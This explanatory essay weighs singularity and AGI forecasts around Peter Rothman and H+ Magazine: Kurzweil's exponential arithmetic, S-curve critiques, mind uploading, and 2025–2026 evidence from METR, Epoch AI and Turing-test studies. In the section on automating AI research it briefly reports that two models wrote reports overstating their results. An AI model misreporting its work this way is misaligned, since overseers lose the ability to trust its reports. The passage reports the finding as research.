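# Peter Rothman's doubts about singularity forecasts, mind uploading and near-term AGI

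## Peter Rothman, H+ Magazine and the claims in dispute

Peter Rothman is a software engineer and early developer of virtual reality who edited H+ Magazine, a publication about technologies that might change human beings. Its publisher, Humanity+, is a non-profit organisation that promotes transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. The disputed predictions, all associated with that movement, are that a "singularity" will arrive around 2045, that computers will soon match people at all kinds of intellectual work, and that a person's mind could one day move into a computer. None of Rothman's own articles on these predictions was available, so the arguments examined here are other writers'.

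### Rothman's career and writing

The transhumanist writer Gennady Stolyarov interviewed Rothman about virtual reality in *How Can Virtual Worlds Help to Improve the Physical World?* and introduced him with a short biography. Rothman holds a master's degree. He led the development of Live365.com, an internet audio service, and ran a product development and engineering team for the software company MetaTools, later MetaCreations. He also founded a startup and negotiated its sale, and was chief scientist of a company that used biometrics to prevent fraud. His virtual reality work included tools for displaying financial data and a concept for training US Army infantry without cumbersome equipment. His listed specialties include artificial intelligence, mathematics, simulation and text analysis. The biography describes a career in building and selling software, and mentions no academic research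 on brains or the theory of intelligence.

The biography has no dates, so it doesn't show when Rothman became editor. But the references below it include Microsoft's official site for HoloLens, a headset the company announced in January 2015, so he was editor in that year or later.

Stolyarov also lists two of Rothman's articles on virtual reality, "Welcome To Mixed Reality" and "Retro VR", a brief review of head-mounted displays from the 1990s. The blog Afflictor quotes two more at length. One is a report from an event held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, sometime between 2012 and 2017, when Arati Prabhakar was its director. Rothman had gone mainly to hear about a "cortical modem", a device that would put images directly into the visual cortex without glasses or goggles. The short-term goal was an implant the size of two stacked nickels that would cost about $10 to make and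 have the visual quality of an early LED digital clock. Rothman wrote that a more advanced version could restore lost senses and replace every virtual reality display, and that a working modem would make "electronic telepathy and telekinesis" possible. Afflictor called the report "breathless", and a reader who knew only this article would take Rothman for an enthusiast.

In the other piece, Rothman argued that death is not well defined and that its definition has changed substantially over time. He rejected two definitions from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* as circular: the irreversible end of an organism's functioning and the irreversible loss of personhood. He instead defined death as the condition from which nobody can bring you back. By this definition, the boundary moves whenever doctors learn to revive people they previously could not. Both articles deal with subjects close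 to mind uploading, but neither commits him to a view on uploading or the singularity.

### The magazine and its disagreements

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, later renamed Humanity+, in 1998. "H+" is the usual abbreviation for both the transhumanist movement and the magazine. The magazine's first editor was R.U. Sirius, the pen name of Ken Goffman, who had earlier helped create *Mondo 2000*, a magazine of the technological counterculture. According to *Nick Gillespie Interviews RU Sirius and Jay Cornell on Transhumanism*, Sirius worked with Cornell at H+, and the two later wrote an encyclopedia of transhumanism. io9's interview with Sirius at the launch, *Transhumanist Tech Is A Boner Pill That Sets Up a Firewall*, described the future the magazine presented as hopeful, full of gadgets and "genetic cures for death".

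John Madera's *HERE is an interesting site* (2009) reproduces the magazine's statement of its scope, which covers longevity, performance enhancement, self-modification, virtual reality and the meeting of nanotechnology, biology, computing and cognitive science. The statement also lists "The Singularity", in quotation marks, as one subject among several. The coverage still leaned towards belief. The post *transhumanists at h+ vs. a skeptical biologist* (2010), by the programmer Greg Fish on the sceptical blog Weird Things, called the magazine very enthusiastic about the singularity of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author whose predicted dates for it are the best known. Fish wrote the post because H+ had printed an attack on uploading by the biologist Athena Andreadis, a choice he found unusual.

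The magazine's contributors and the wider movement continued to disagree about uploading. In March 2014 H+ ran an op-ed by Keith Wiley replying to the philosopher Susan Schneider, who had raised doubts about uploading in *The New York Times*. Patrick Hopkins, a philosophy professor and transhumanist, was on the other side. The New Atlantis, a journal unfriendly to the movement, reported with some relish that he was going to tell an H+ conference that uploading would not preserve personal identity.

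Transhumanists also quarrelled over values. Zoltan Istvan had proposed "three laws of transhumanism" based on radical individualism, and in October 2014 the magazine published Micah Redding's reply that a transhumanist future depends on people recognising how much they need one another. The Christian Transhumanist Association's notice of the article in *H+ Magazine* suggests how varied the readership was. Sirius has since found parts of the movement hard to recognise. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, a conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres, he called it "bizarre" to hold that the worst thing about human extinction would be the lost potential of the future. He said he had seldom met the idea as editor, a job he held from 2007 to 2010 by his account.

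So the magazine did not require contributors to hold a particular set of views. Dissent is much better documented on uploading and ethics than on the date of the singularity, where the best available evidence is Fish's impression of general enthusiasm.

### What the predictions mean

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, explains that when futurists borrow the word, the function they have in mind is the rate of progress. The analogy is loose, because the exponential curves Kurzweil draws rise faster and faster but have a finite value at every date, so they don't mark any year as the break. He uses "the singularity" to mean a period when machine intelligence makes change too fast and deep for human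 life to stay recognisable.

Kurzweil has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human being can do. Extrapolating from the growth of computing, he also predicts that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created. In 2010 he put the accuracy of his past predictions at 86 percent, but *Machines of Loving Grace* adds that some independent estimates were much lower.

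Others use "singularity" to mean something else. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, part of a book by a self-described believer, says that the many competing definitions cause confusion, and defines the singularity as a radical break in human history, set off by the emergence of AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans". Kurzweil's definition centers instead on people merging with machines. One could expect either event without the other, so evidence against a merger in 2045 would not refute the prediction that AIs will surpass humans.

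Both depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Narrow AI is built for one task or a small family of tasks. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* gives the example of software that finds the quickest journey between two points, and treats AGI as fundamentally different. Today's large language models don't fit either definition well. They weren't built for a single task, and the same model can write software, translate and answer questions in most academic fields, but people disagree about whether their abilities cover the full human range.

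The meaning of "general" was disputed well before such models existed. A commenter on Fish's 2011 Weird Things post, *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords*, asked whether AIs would never surpass humans in a general sense, even in a million years. Fish replied that the question made little sense, because computers had always surpassed people at calculation and statistical analysis. In the post itself, he wrote that he had repeatedly asked for a definition of superhuman intelligence, and that every answer amounted to doing what humans do, only faster. But a person who solves a puzzle in half the time, with the same result, is not twice as clever. This is a fair objection to definitions based on speed, but it applies less to AGI as defined above, which concerns the range of work a system can do. Researchers can check that range task by task.

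Mind uploading means copying or moving a person's mind into a computer. A copy leaves the original person still mortal and may be of little comfort to them, while a move is supposed to take them into the computer. Hopkins objected to the idea of moving a mind. He argued that people who hope for this say they are materialists but treat the mind as separable from the body, as dualists do.

### Transhumanists who reject the dates

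Journalists and bloggers often lump transhumanism together with belief in the singularity. Fish blamed this on Kurzweil's prominence, because he is the man reporters consult about both and he embraces both with equal enthusiasm. Fish pointed out that one can be a transhumanist without being a "Singularitarian".

The definitions support him. Transhumanism is a view about what people may and should do, while the singularity is a forecast. Someone can think it right to slow ageing, edit genes or implant devices in the brain, and also think that AGI is two centuries away. The movement's history doesn't tie it to a forecast about computers either. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traces its roots to rational humanism and, earlier, to Francis Bacon's project of "effecting all things possible" by mastering nature through science.

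The same separation holds for uploading. In *Transhumanism and Mind Uploading Are Not the Same*, Stolyarov (2013) argued that a favourable view of uploading is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a transhumanist. Hopkins, for example, is a transhumanist who does not hold that view. Stolyarov was answering a critic who had attacked the idea of uploading a mind and then destroying the body. He wrote that no serious transhumanist he knew of endorsed that procedure, and he thought it was about the most counterproductive thing a person who wanted to go on living could do.

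Scepticism about Kurzweil's schedule was also common among people who took advanced AI very seriously. On LessWrong, a forum that regularly discusses superhuman AI, someone posted an article by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen arguing that the singularity was not close, under the title *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*. One commenter, irritated by the title, guessed that more people on the forum believed in the God of the Bible than in Kurzweil's schedule. Another called this good hyperbole, then added that it was not really hyperbole. Two commenters may not represent the forum, but both were annoyed by the assumption that anyone there needed talking out of the schedule. The first also objected to the phrase "the singularity" because it suggested a single agreed event.

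*The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology edited by More and Vita-More (2013), provides more formal evidence. It includes a critical discussion of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's concept of the singularity, with Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Max More among the participants. Natasha Vita-More, the other editor, is the executive director of Humanity+, the organisation behind Rothman's magazine, and she thought criticism of the singularity belonged in a standard collection of transhumanist writing. An editor of H+ who doubted Kurzweil's dates would have been joining an argument his colleagues were already having.

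Doubt of this kind differs from the scepticism of AI researchers at the time. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, reported "overall skepticism" about a coming singularity and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers would design ever more intelligent computers. Enthusiasts could attribute that to professional caution or a lack of sympathy with the idea. They could not easily say the same of a fellow transhumanist, who wants longer lives and better minds and has good reason to hope that the technology comes soon. Such a sceptic is harder to dismiss but could still be wrong, so the predictions have to be judged on the evidence.

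### Three separate questions

A person who says "I don't believe in the singularity" may doubt any of several things. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey that also quotes the 2009 panel, has separate entries for the claims that superintelligent machines are too far off to worry about, that there is no obvious path from current AI to AGI, and that superintelligence is impossible. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, is not neutral, since he compares denying the risks from AI to denying climate change. The three claims need different answers, because someone who thinks AGI is far away accepts that it can exist, while someone who sees no path to it may have no opinion about the date.

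Kurzweil infers a date for the singularity from measured past growth and the assumption that it will continue, both of which can be tested. The method could be bad even if the date proved correct, since a forecaster can be right by luck. It could also work for the price of computation but fail to predict intelligence, if intelligence does not rise as computation gets cheaper.

How far AI is from general intelligence depends on what machines can do, as shown by tests and real work, not on Kurzweil's curves. Even if AGI arrived next year, critics of his reasoning could still be right about it. A singularity would also require machines to go beyond matching people and transform the world faster than people can follow.

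Whether minds can be uploaded depends partly on neuroscience, including what one would have to record from a brain and whether a computer could run it. An engineer might build AGI without learning how to copy a particular person. In principle, someone might also upload a person without knowing how to build AGI, because copying a working brain might not require a theory of why it works. Even a perfect copy, with all the original's memories, would not answer Hopkins's objection, because he doubts that the copy would be the same person.

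## Predicting the singularity from exponential trends

### Rothman's experience of exponential forecasts

In a Facebook interview, *Peter Rothman Can We Really Predict Accurately As We Approach The Singularity?* (2018), Rothman says he first heard of the singularity around 1990, when he was an engineer working on electronic warfare for the US military. Someone asked him what he could do with an aircraft computer more powerful than all the computers in the Soviet Union. The comparison had its own unit, the Soviet Computing Unit, which went back to a 1986 CIA report. The question was based on Moore's law, a rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every 18 months, which implied that a machine nobody could build in 1990 would eventually fit into an aircraft. Rothman says this has happened, and that current flight computers commonly exceed one unit.

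Rothman wanted enough computing power to predict how a network of air defences would respond to an attack. His program would explore a tree of possible future states, which he says gets huge very quickly. If each state can lead to ten others, looking one step further ahead takes about ten times the computation, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. Better methods can prune the tree, but the example shows why predicting computing power isn't enough to predict what computers will be able to do.

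Rothman is less definite about hype. He says that two government programmes of the 1980s, the US Strategic Computing Initiative and Japan's Fifth Generation project, "supposedly" all "failed", and he puts "failed" in quotation marks, as if he doubted the verdict. He criticises Kurzweil only briefly, saying there are "a number of things that the conventional singularity thinking misses". He promises a partial list of missed points and fallacies, but the interview ends before he names any. He also says that the idea was common in classified work two years before Kurzweil's first book on it, which the interviewer identifies as *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. That book in fact came out in 1999. Rothman evidently accepted that computing power had grown exponentially, since he had planned a project around it, but he disputed what Kurzweil inferred from the growth.

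### How Kurzweil reaches 2045

Kurzweil relies on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress speeds up further progress and so grows exponentially. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, for instance by two each year. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil also described "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

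In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used the law to predict a date for the singularity. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs his calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil compares the computing capacity he expects the world to add each year with the capacity of all living human brains, both measured in calculations per second.

| Quantity | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s | Basis |
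|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | Extrapolation from past prices |
| Yearly spending on computation | $10¹² | $10¹² | Extrapolation from over $10¹¹ when he wrote |
| New capacity each year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ | Multiplication |
| Capacity of all human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Estimate |
| New capacity divided by brain capacity | 1 | 1 billion | Division |

Kurzweil projects that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. At that price, spending a trillion dollars would add 10²⁶ calculations per second in a year, the low end of his range, which extends to 10²⁹. His figure for humanity equals 10¹⁶ per brain, with the population rounded up to ten billion. The only measured inputs are past computer prices and spending at the time of writing.

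For Kurzweil's date of 2045 to hold, the computing capacity that $1,000 buys must rise a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. That takes 30 doublings in 13 years, or one about every five months. If capacity doubled every 18 months, as in Moore's law, the same growth would take 45 years and end in the late 2070s, three decades late. The 2045 date therefore depends on the "double" exponential. The estimate of the brain's capacity looks less reliable, but an error in it would matter less. If it were a thousand times too low, machines would need ten more doublings, which would take about four years at Kurzweil's pace.

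The oddest part of Kurzweil's forecast is his threshold for the singularity. He expects machines in the early 2030s to add as much capacity each year as all human brains have, but he does not count this as the singularity because the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough. He sets the threshold at a billion times that much capacity added each year. AI Impacts finds it unclear why a ratio of a billion would transform society when a ratio of one would not, and suggests that a billion makes more sense as an upper bound, by which something disruptive should already have happened. The choice of threshold moves the date by more than a decade, and no measurement of computers or brains could settle which threshold is right.

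AI Impacts also objects to inferring intelligence from computing capacity. Kurzweil points out that machines are more accurate than brains and can run at peak capacity all the time. But a machine can have these advantages without being superior overall, just as a calculator can be more accurate than an accountant without being better at accounting.

### Why early growth hides its ceiling

If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every d years, its value after t years is

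N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d).

This formula has no upper limit. A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts in almost the same way but levels off at a ceiling K:

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d)).

The table compares the two for a quantity that starts at 1 and initially doubles every year, with a ceiling of 1,000 on the logistic curve.

| Years | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
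| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the curves differ by 3 percent, less than the error in most measurements of technology. With a ceiling of 10,000, the logistic curve would be at 31.9 instead of 31.0. Someone with only the first five years of data could not tell a ceiling of 1,000 from one of 10,000, or from no ceiling. If the ceiling is 1,000, the exponential forecast is more than thirty times too high by year fifteen.

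Even without a ceiling, exponential growth stays finite at every date. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), points out that a literal singularity needs growth faster than any exponential. Double exponential growth is faster than any exponential, but it is also finite at every date. Exponential growth need not feel like an explosion either. A later CITP post gives the example of a savings account at 1 percent interest, which grows exponentially without making anyone unimaginably rich.

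Hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, goes to infinity at a finite date. For example, the quantity 1/(2045 − t), where t is the year, doubles whenever the time left before 2045 halves. It doubles between 2025 and 2035, again by 2040, again by mid-2042, and infinitely many times before 2045. A quantity follows such a curve if its speed of growth is proportional to the square of its current level, whereas in exponential growth the speed is proportional to the level itself.

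Kurzweil has drawn curves of both kinds. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes him as one of the first to arrange the major shifts in evolution along a hyperbola. But he doesn't predict infinity. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is difficult to see past from outside.

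Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) extended a line on one of Kurzweil's log-log plots, in which both axes count in powers of ten, and got a singularity that was due almost immediately rather than 40 years later. Kurzweil replied by email that extending a log-log plot isn't valid and that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis. He was right, because when an axis counts powers of ten back from the present, the present is infinitely far along it, whatever the year, so a line heading toward the present is no evidence about the future.

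### Modis on S-curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the ceiling is close. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argued that every exponential curve representing real growth is part of a logistic curve. He calculated that the "knee", the stage at which growth begins to look explosive, comes no later than about 13 percent of the way to the ceiling. In the example above, that is 130, reached a little after year seven, and the remaining rise is less than eightfold. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he applied this to Kurzweil's "knee" and concluded that the remaining growth was only about ten times the growth already achieved.

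But an exponential curve has no particular point at which it turns upward. The apparent bend, or knee, moves when someone rescales the chart's axes. Modis's factor of ten depends on locating the knee, so seeing one in the history of computing doesn't show how far away the ceiling is.

Modis also argued that growth was already slowing. He wrote that US economic output no longer followed an exponential, that Moore's law was nearing its end, and that the number of internet users had stopped growing. He added that society curbs runaway trends, as it had done with deaths in car accidents. Kurzweil replied in the same volume that most of these examples were irrelevant, because the law of accelerating returns covers the capacity and price-performance of information technologies. Car accidents and economic output are not information technologies, and the number of people online must level off when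 everyone is online. Modis was also wrong about the internet, which billions more people have since joined. Kurzweil wrote that the proper measure of computing is calculations per second per constant dollar, and that this measure had risen without a slowdown for more than a century.

Kurzweil agreed that each particular technology follows an S-curve. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, then moved to transistors and later to integrated circuits, and each new technology improved rapidly as the previous one levelled off. He counted five such "paradigms" in computing and expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth. Modis objected that a chain of small S-curves is part of a larger one, which also levels off. Kurzweil called this irrelevant, but he accepted that physics sets a limit, and put it trillions of times above the computing power of the day.

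Modis and Kurzweil both believed in a ceiling. Modis placed it about one power of ten away, and Kurzweil at least twelve. Kurzweil had the better argument about which measure to use, since his calculation depends on the price of computation. However, his physical limit gives only the improvement that nature allows. It doesn't show whether engineers will find the next technology before the current one runs out, and four past successions are a small sample to judge from.

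Modis wrote that if change was really growing exponentially, the year 2025 alone should bring more milestones than the entire twentieth century, for which his list included the transistor, nuclear energy, the discovery of DNA's structure and the internet. Nothing like that happened in 2025, despite the progress in AI. This is strong evidence against extrapolating from lists of historic events, which depend on what the compiler thinks is important, but very little evidence against the price trend.

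### Allen on software and the brain

In a 2011 article, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves accepted the growth of hardware but questioned where the software would come from. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the argument considers three ways to get software for human-level AI: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought none of them likely to succeed by 2045. He argued that brain science advances irregularly, through discoveries nobody can schedule, and faces a "complexity brake" because the more scientists understand, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Duplicating a brain would also require knowing how its parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes Allen and Greaves's comparison to a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone.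 Allen said research on building AI from scratch was far from the goal and not improving exponentially.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. The complaint has some substance, since in the book Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and says that understanding the organisation of intelligence is even more critical. He expected that understanding to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of scanning tools and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year. But doubling the data about the brain doesn't double our understanding of it, which is what the complexity brake concerns.

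In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil gave a better answer on software in general. He cited a production planning problem, studied by the mathematician Martin Grötschel, that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in that 43-million-fold improvement and better algorithms for about 43,000, so software can evidently improve faster than hardware. But planning problems of this kind have a precise definition and a correct answer, so researchers always know what they are trying to speed up, whereas nobody in 2011 could specify human intelligence in the same way.

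AI Impacts concluded that Allen had not given enough support for anyone to judge his claims, because "slow" and "far" can't be turned into a date without some measure of speed and distance. Kurzweil's argument that software would develop fast had the same gap, since he never expressed software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress.

### Kurzweil's forecasting record

Without such a measure, people often rely on Kurzweil's reputation. Bill Gates once called him the best at predicting the future of AI, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, though some independent scores fall far below the 86 percent he gave himself. Part of the gap comes from how the predictions are scored, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* found difficult. The article said his record was worth checking because his businesses depended on his credibility, including a university that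 charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training. When *Newsweek* tried to score his predictions, he sent the magazine an angry letter, according to Gizmodo's *Can Ray Kurzweil’s Rosy Predictions Stand Up To Fact-Checking?*

Some of Kurzweil's predictions are specific enough to check. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) quotes his forecast that life expectancy would exceed one hundred by that year and compares it with the US figure of 78.9. The post also faults his prediction about conversation with on-screen characters, which in 2019 mostly meant choosing among a few text responses. Chatbots could hold open-ended conversations within four years, so someone who allows a few years' delay would count this prediction as a near miss rather than a failure. The life expectancy forecast fails even with that allowance. A list of failures can't supply a success rate, but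 this one suggests that his errors are much larger in medicine than in computing, and the singularity requires change in both.

The detail in Kurzweil's forecasts also makes them less likely to be right. The LessWrong post *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* names "detailed storytelling" as one of the book's two persistent problems. If a story has five independent details, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 33 percent. The reviewer's other complaint is that Kurzweil picked technologies that fit his law and left out the many that did not. This matters for his 2045 date because a law drawn only from successes doesn't show how often such trends fail.

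### Trends up to late 2026

Researchers now have some of the measures that Allen and Kurzweil lacked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

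These results count strongly against Allen's view of AI research. They also fit poorly with both sides of the old debate about the brain, because today's models come mainly from training large networks on data. Developers built them from scratch, which was Allen's third route, while Kurzweil had expected the most from the first.

A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase each year. At that rate, 27 hours would become 27,000 in three years, or more than 13 years of full-time work. But the rise from one hour to 27 is fewer than five doublings. That corresponds to the first five years of the worked example, when a ceiling of 1,000 had lowered the curve by only 3 percent. The trend so far is therefore consistent with both the growth Kurzweil would expect and the early part of an S-curve.

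Costs have fallen at a similar pace. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. This example is unusually steep, since the average rate would have produced a drop of about 47-fold. The estimate combines cheaper hardware with better software and supports Kurzweil's claim that software need not lag. It doesn't confirm the first row of his calculation, which covers only the price of raw computation.

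Under the law of accelerating returns, progress also feeds on itself. For AI, the most direct test of this is whether AI systems speed up the development of their successors. If they sped it up enough, growth could outrun an exponential and resemble the hyperbola for a while. Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and an internal index of model capability had kept rising steadily. One model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

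Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's most senior executives, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The two accounts could both be true if AI's help only offsets the growing difficulty of the work, or if the speed-up is very recent. For now the October account is stronger evidence because it includes a measured rate of progress, while Kavukcuoglu gave his opinion of the causes.

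Epoch AI tested the inventive part of the work in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

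## The gap between existing AI and general intelligence

### The argument from narrow AI

An AI system could get better at writing software every few months and still be useless for most other work. AGI would have to do many kinds of work, and in the 2010s many people who doubted that it was near pointed to how few kinds existing systems could do.

Peter Kassan, who thought AI had produced mostly empty promises for over 50 years, listed its recent successes: victories at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, software that looked for cancer in X-rays, self-driving cars and personal assistants. He mistakenly credited both victories to IBM's Deep Blue, which played only chess. IBM needed a different system, Watson, for *Jeopardy!*, which is a good example of how narrow these systems were.

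Chatbots only briefly seemed more general. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33 percent of the judges in a Turing test, where judges try to tell a machine from a person through written conversation. Its promoters said it was the first program to pass. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman”*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that Alan Turing had predicted machines would fool people 30 percent of the time by 2000, but had never made that figure the threshold for passing. Kurzweil also rejected the claim, saying that the program's answers were typical of chatbots and that he had seen better.

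The sceptical argument has four steps:

1. Every existing AI system is narrow.
2. Skill at one task does not carry over to others, so better narrow systems do not add up to a general one.
3. Nobody knows another way to build a general system.
4. Therefore, AGI is not near.

In *when every myth you’re trying to debunk isn’t actually wrong…* (Weird Things, 2016), Greg Fish criticized a writer named Dvorsky for defending the prospect of human-like AI by pointing to machines that already beat people at certain tasks. Fish called this the first problem with Dvorsky's article. Such victories prove little by themselves if skill at one task does not carry over to others.

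Whether skill at one task carries over to others depends on how intelligence works. In the forum thread *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, several commenters were persuaded by Robin Hanson's suggestion that intelligence consists of many detailed, specialised parts. One cited Moravec's paradox, explaining that people find seeing and walking easy because their brains have good specialised machinery for them, and find problems hard when they lack such machinery. If Hanson is right, engineers may have to build the parts of an AGI one by one. Another commenter objected that the brain's specialised parts develop through a single, very general learning system. If so, a machine with a good enough learning method could acquire the parts by itself.

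The last step is the weakest, because even if nobody knows how to build a general system now, someone might find out next year. To conclude that AGI is not near, a sceptic also has to assume that such discoveries take a long time or come with years of warning.

### Goertzel's forecast

Ben Goertzel, a transhumanist who works on building AGI and helped popularise the term, rejected that assumption. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) agreed with the sceptics that technology was "still pretty far from human-level AGI", but he expected AGI within one to two decades. He argued that pessimists such as Paul Allen overlooked that science often advances step by step until a breakthrough redirects a whole field.

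His forecast was early even among people who took AGI seriously. He had helped survey experts at a 2009 AGI conference, and most expected human-level AGI this century, with an average estimate around mid-century. He also expected a singularity to follow AGI in much less than the 16 years that Kurzweil allows between 2029 and 2045.

Unpredictable breakthroughs are a good reason to doubt confident claims that AGI is far away, but they don't support any particular date. A breakthrough might take five years or eighty. Goertzel quoted a failed forecast from 1996, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the growth of computing speed with an estimate of the brain's processing power and arrived at 2021 for the singularity. Goertzel's own forecast is for 2025 to 2035, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

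### How language models changed the argument

With large language models, existing AI systems are no longer all narrow, and each model gets its varied abilities from one broad course of training. This fits the commenter's picture of a general learning system better than Hanson's picture of a collection of parts. A sceptic can reply that the training data covers every field the models do well in, so their breadth may come from the data rather than from applying skills from one field to another.

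The claim that nobody knows a path to AGI has also weakened. Yampolskiy noted in 2021 that the leading systems didn't seem to have reached a limit as developers increased their size and computing power. Developers have since taken this approach much further, though nobody has shown that it leads to AGI.

According to TechNews' *圖靈假設一開始就錯了* (2026), the computer scientist Peter Denning argues in his book *Turing's Mistake* that AI can never master tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. This is a serious objection to systems that learn largely from text. But people also can't fully state what makes a conversation sound human, and language models have learned to sound convincingly human in conversation.

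### Turing tests and Kurzweil's 2029 forecast

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then say which was the person. A judge who guessed would choose the AI as the person half the time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it 73 percent of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 reached 56 percent, not significantly different from half.

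In the same experiment, GPT-4o scored 21 percent and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns users' statements into questions, scored 23 percent. GPT-4o can do far more intellectual work than ELIZA, so the test evidently measures something other than that ability. Popular AI (2026) reported in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* that the models became more convincing when told to act like ordinary people instead of polished assistants.

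*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model also passed in Finnish, in an experiment that 36 people completed. Judges had to ask at least three rounds of questions before making their final decision. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, also tested imitation outside conversation. They ran 72,191 tests covering six tasks, including captioning images, associating words and estimating colours, and found that the gap between AI and people was narrowing.

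Models do worse in some other versions of the test. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) set no time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. But they used the older GPT-4, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra time helped. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubted that a machine could fool a trained judge for hours and called the test a measure of human gullibility.

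Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. Turing had not specified any rules, so Kurzweil and Kapor wrote their own, which give each of three judges two hours with every candidate. A machine passed the ordinary three-party test four years earlier than Kurzweil predicted, but that doesn't settle the bet because the conversations lasted only five minutes.

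### Performance on real work

Paid work gives a better idea of what AI can do than conversation does. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

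The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, though the leading model still failed nearly six projects in ten. Such a score can rise faster than the underlying ability, because a project changes from a failure to a success when an agent improves from doing 90 percent of it properly to doing all of it.

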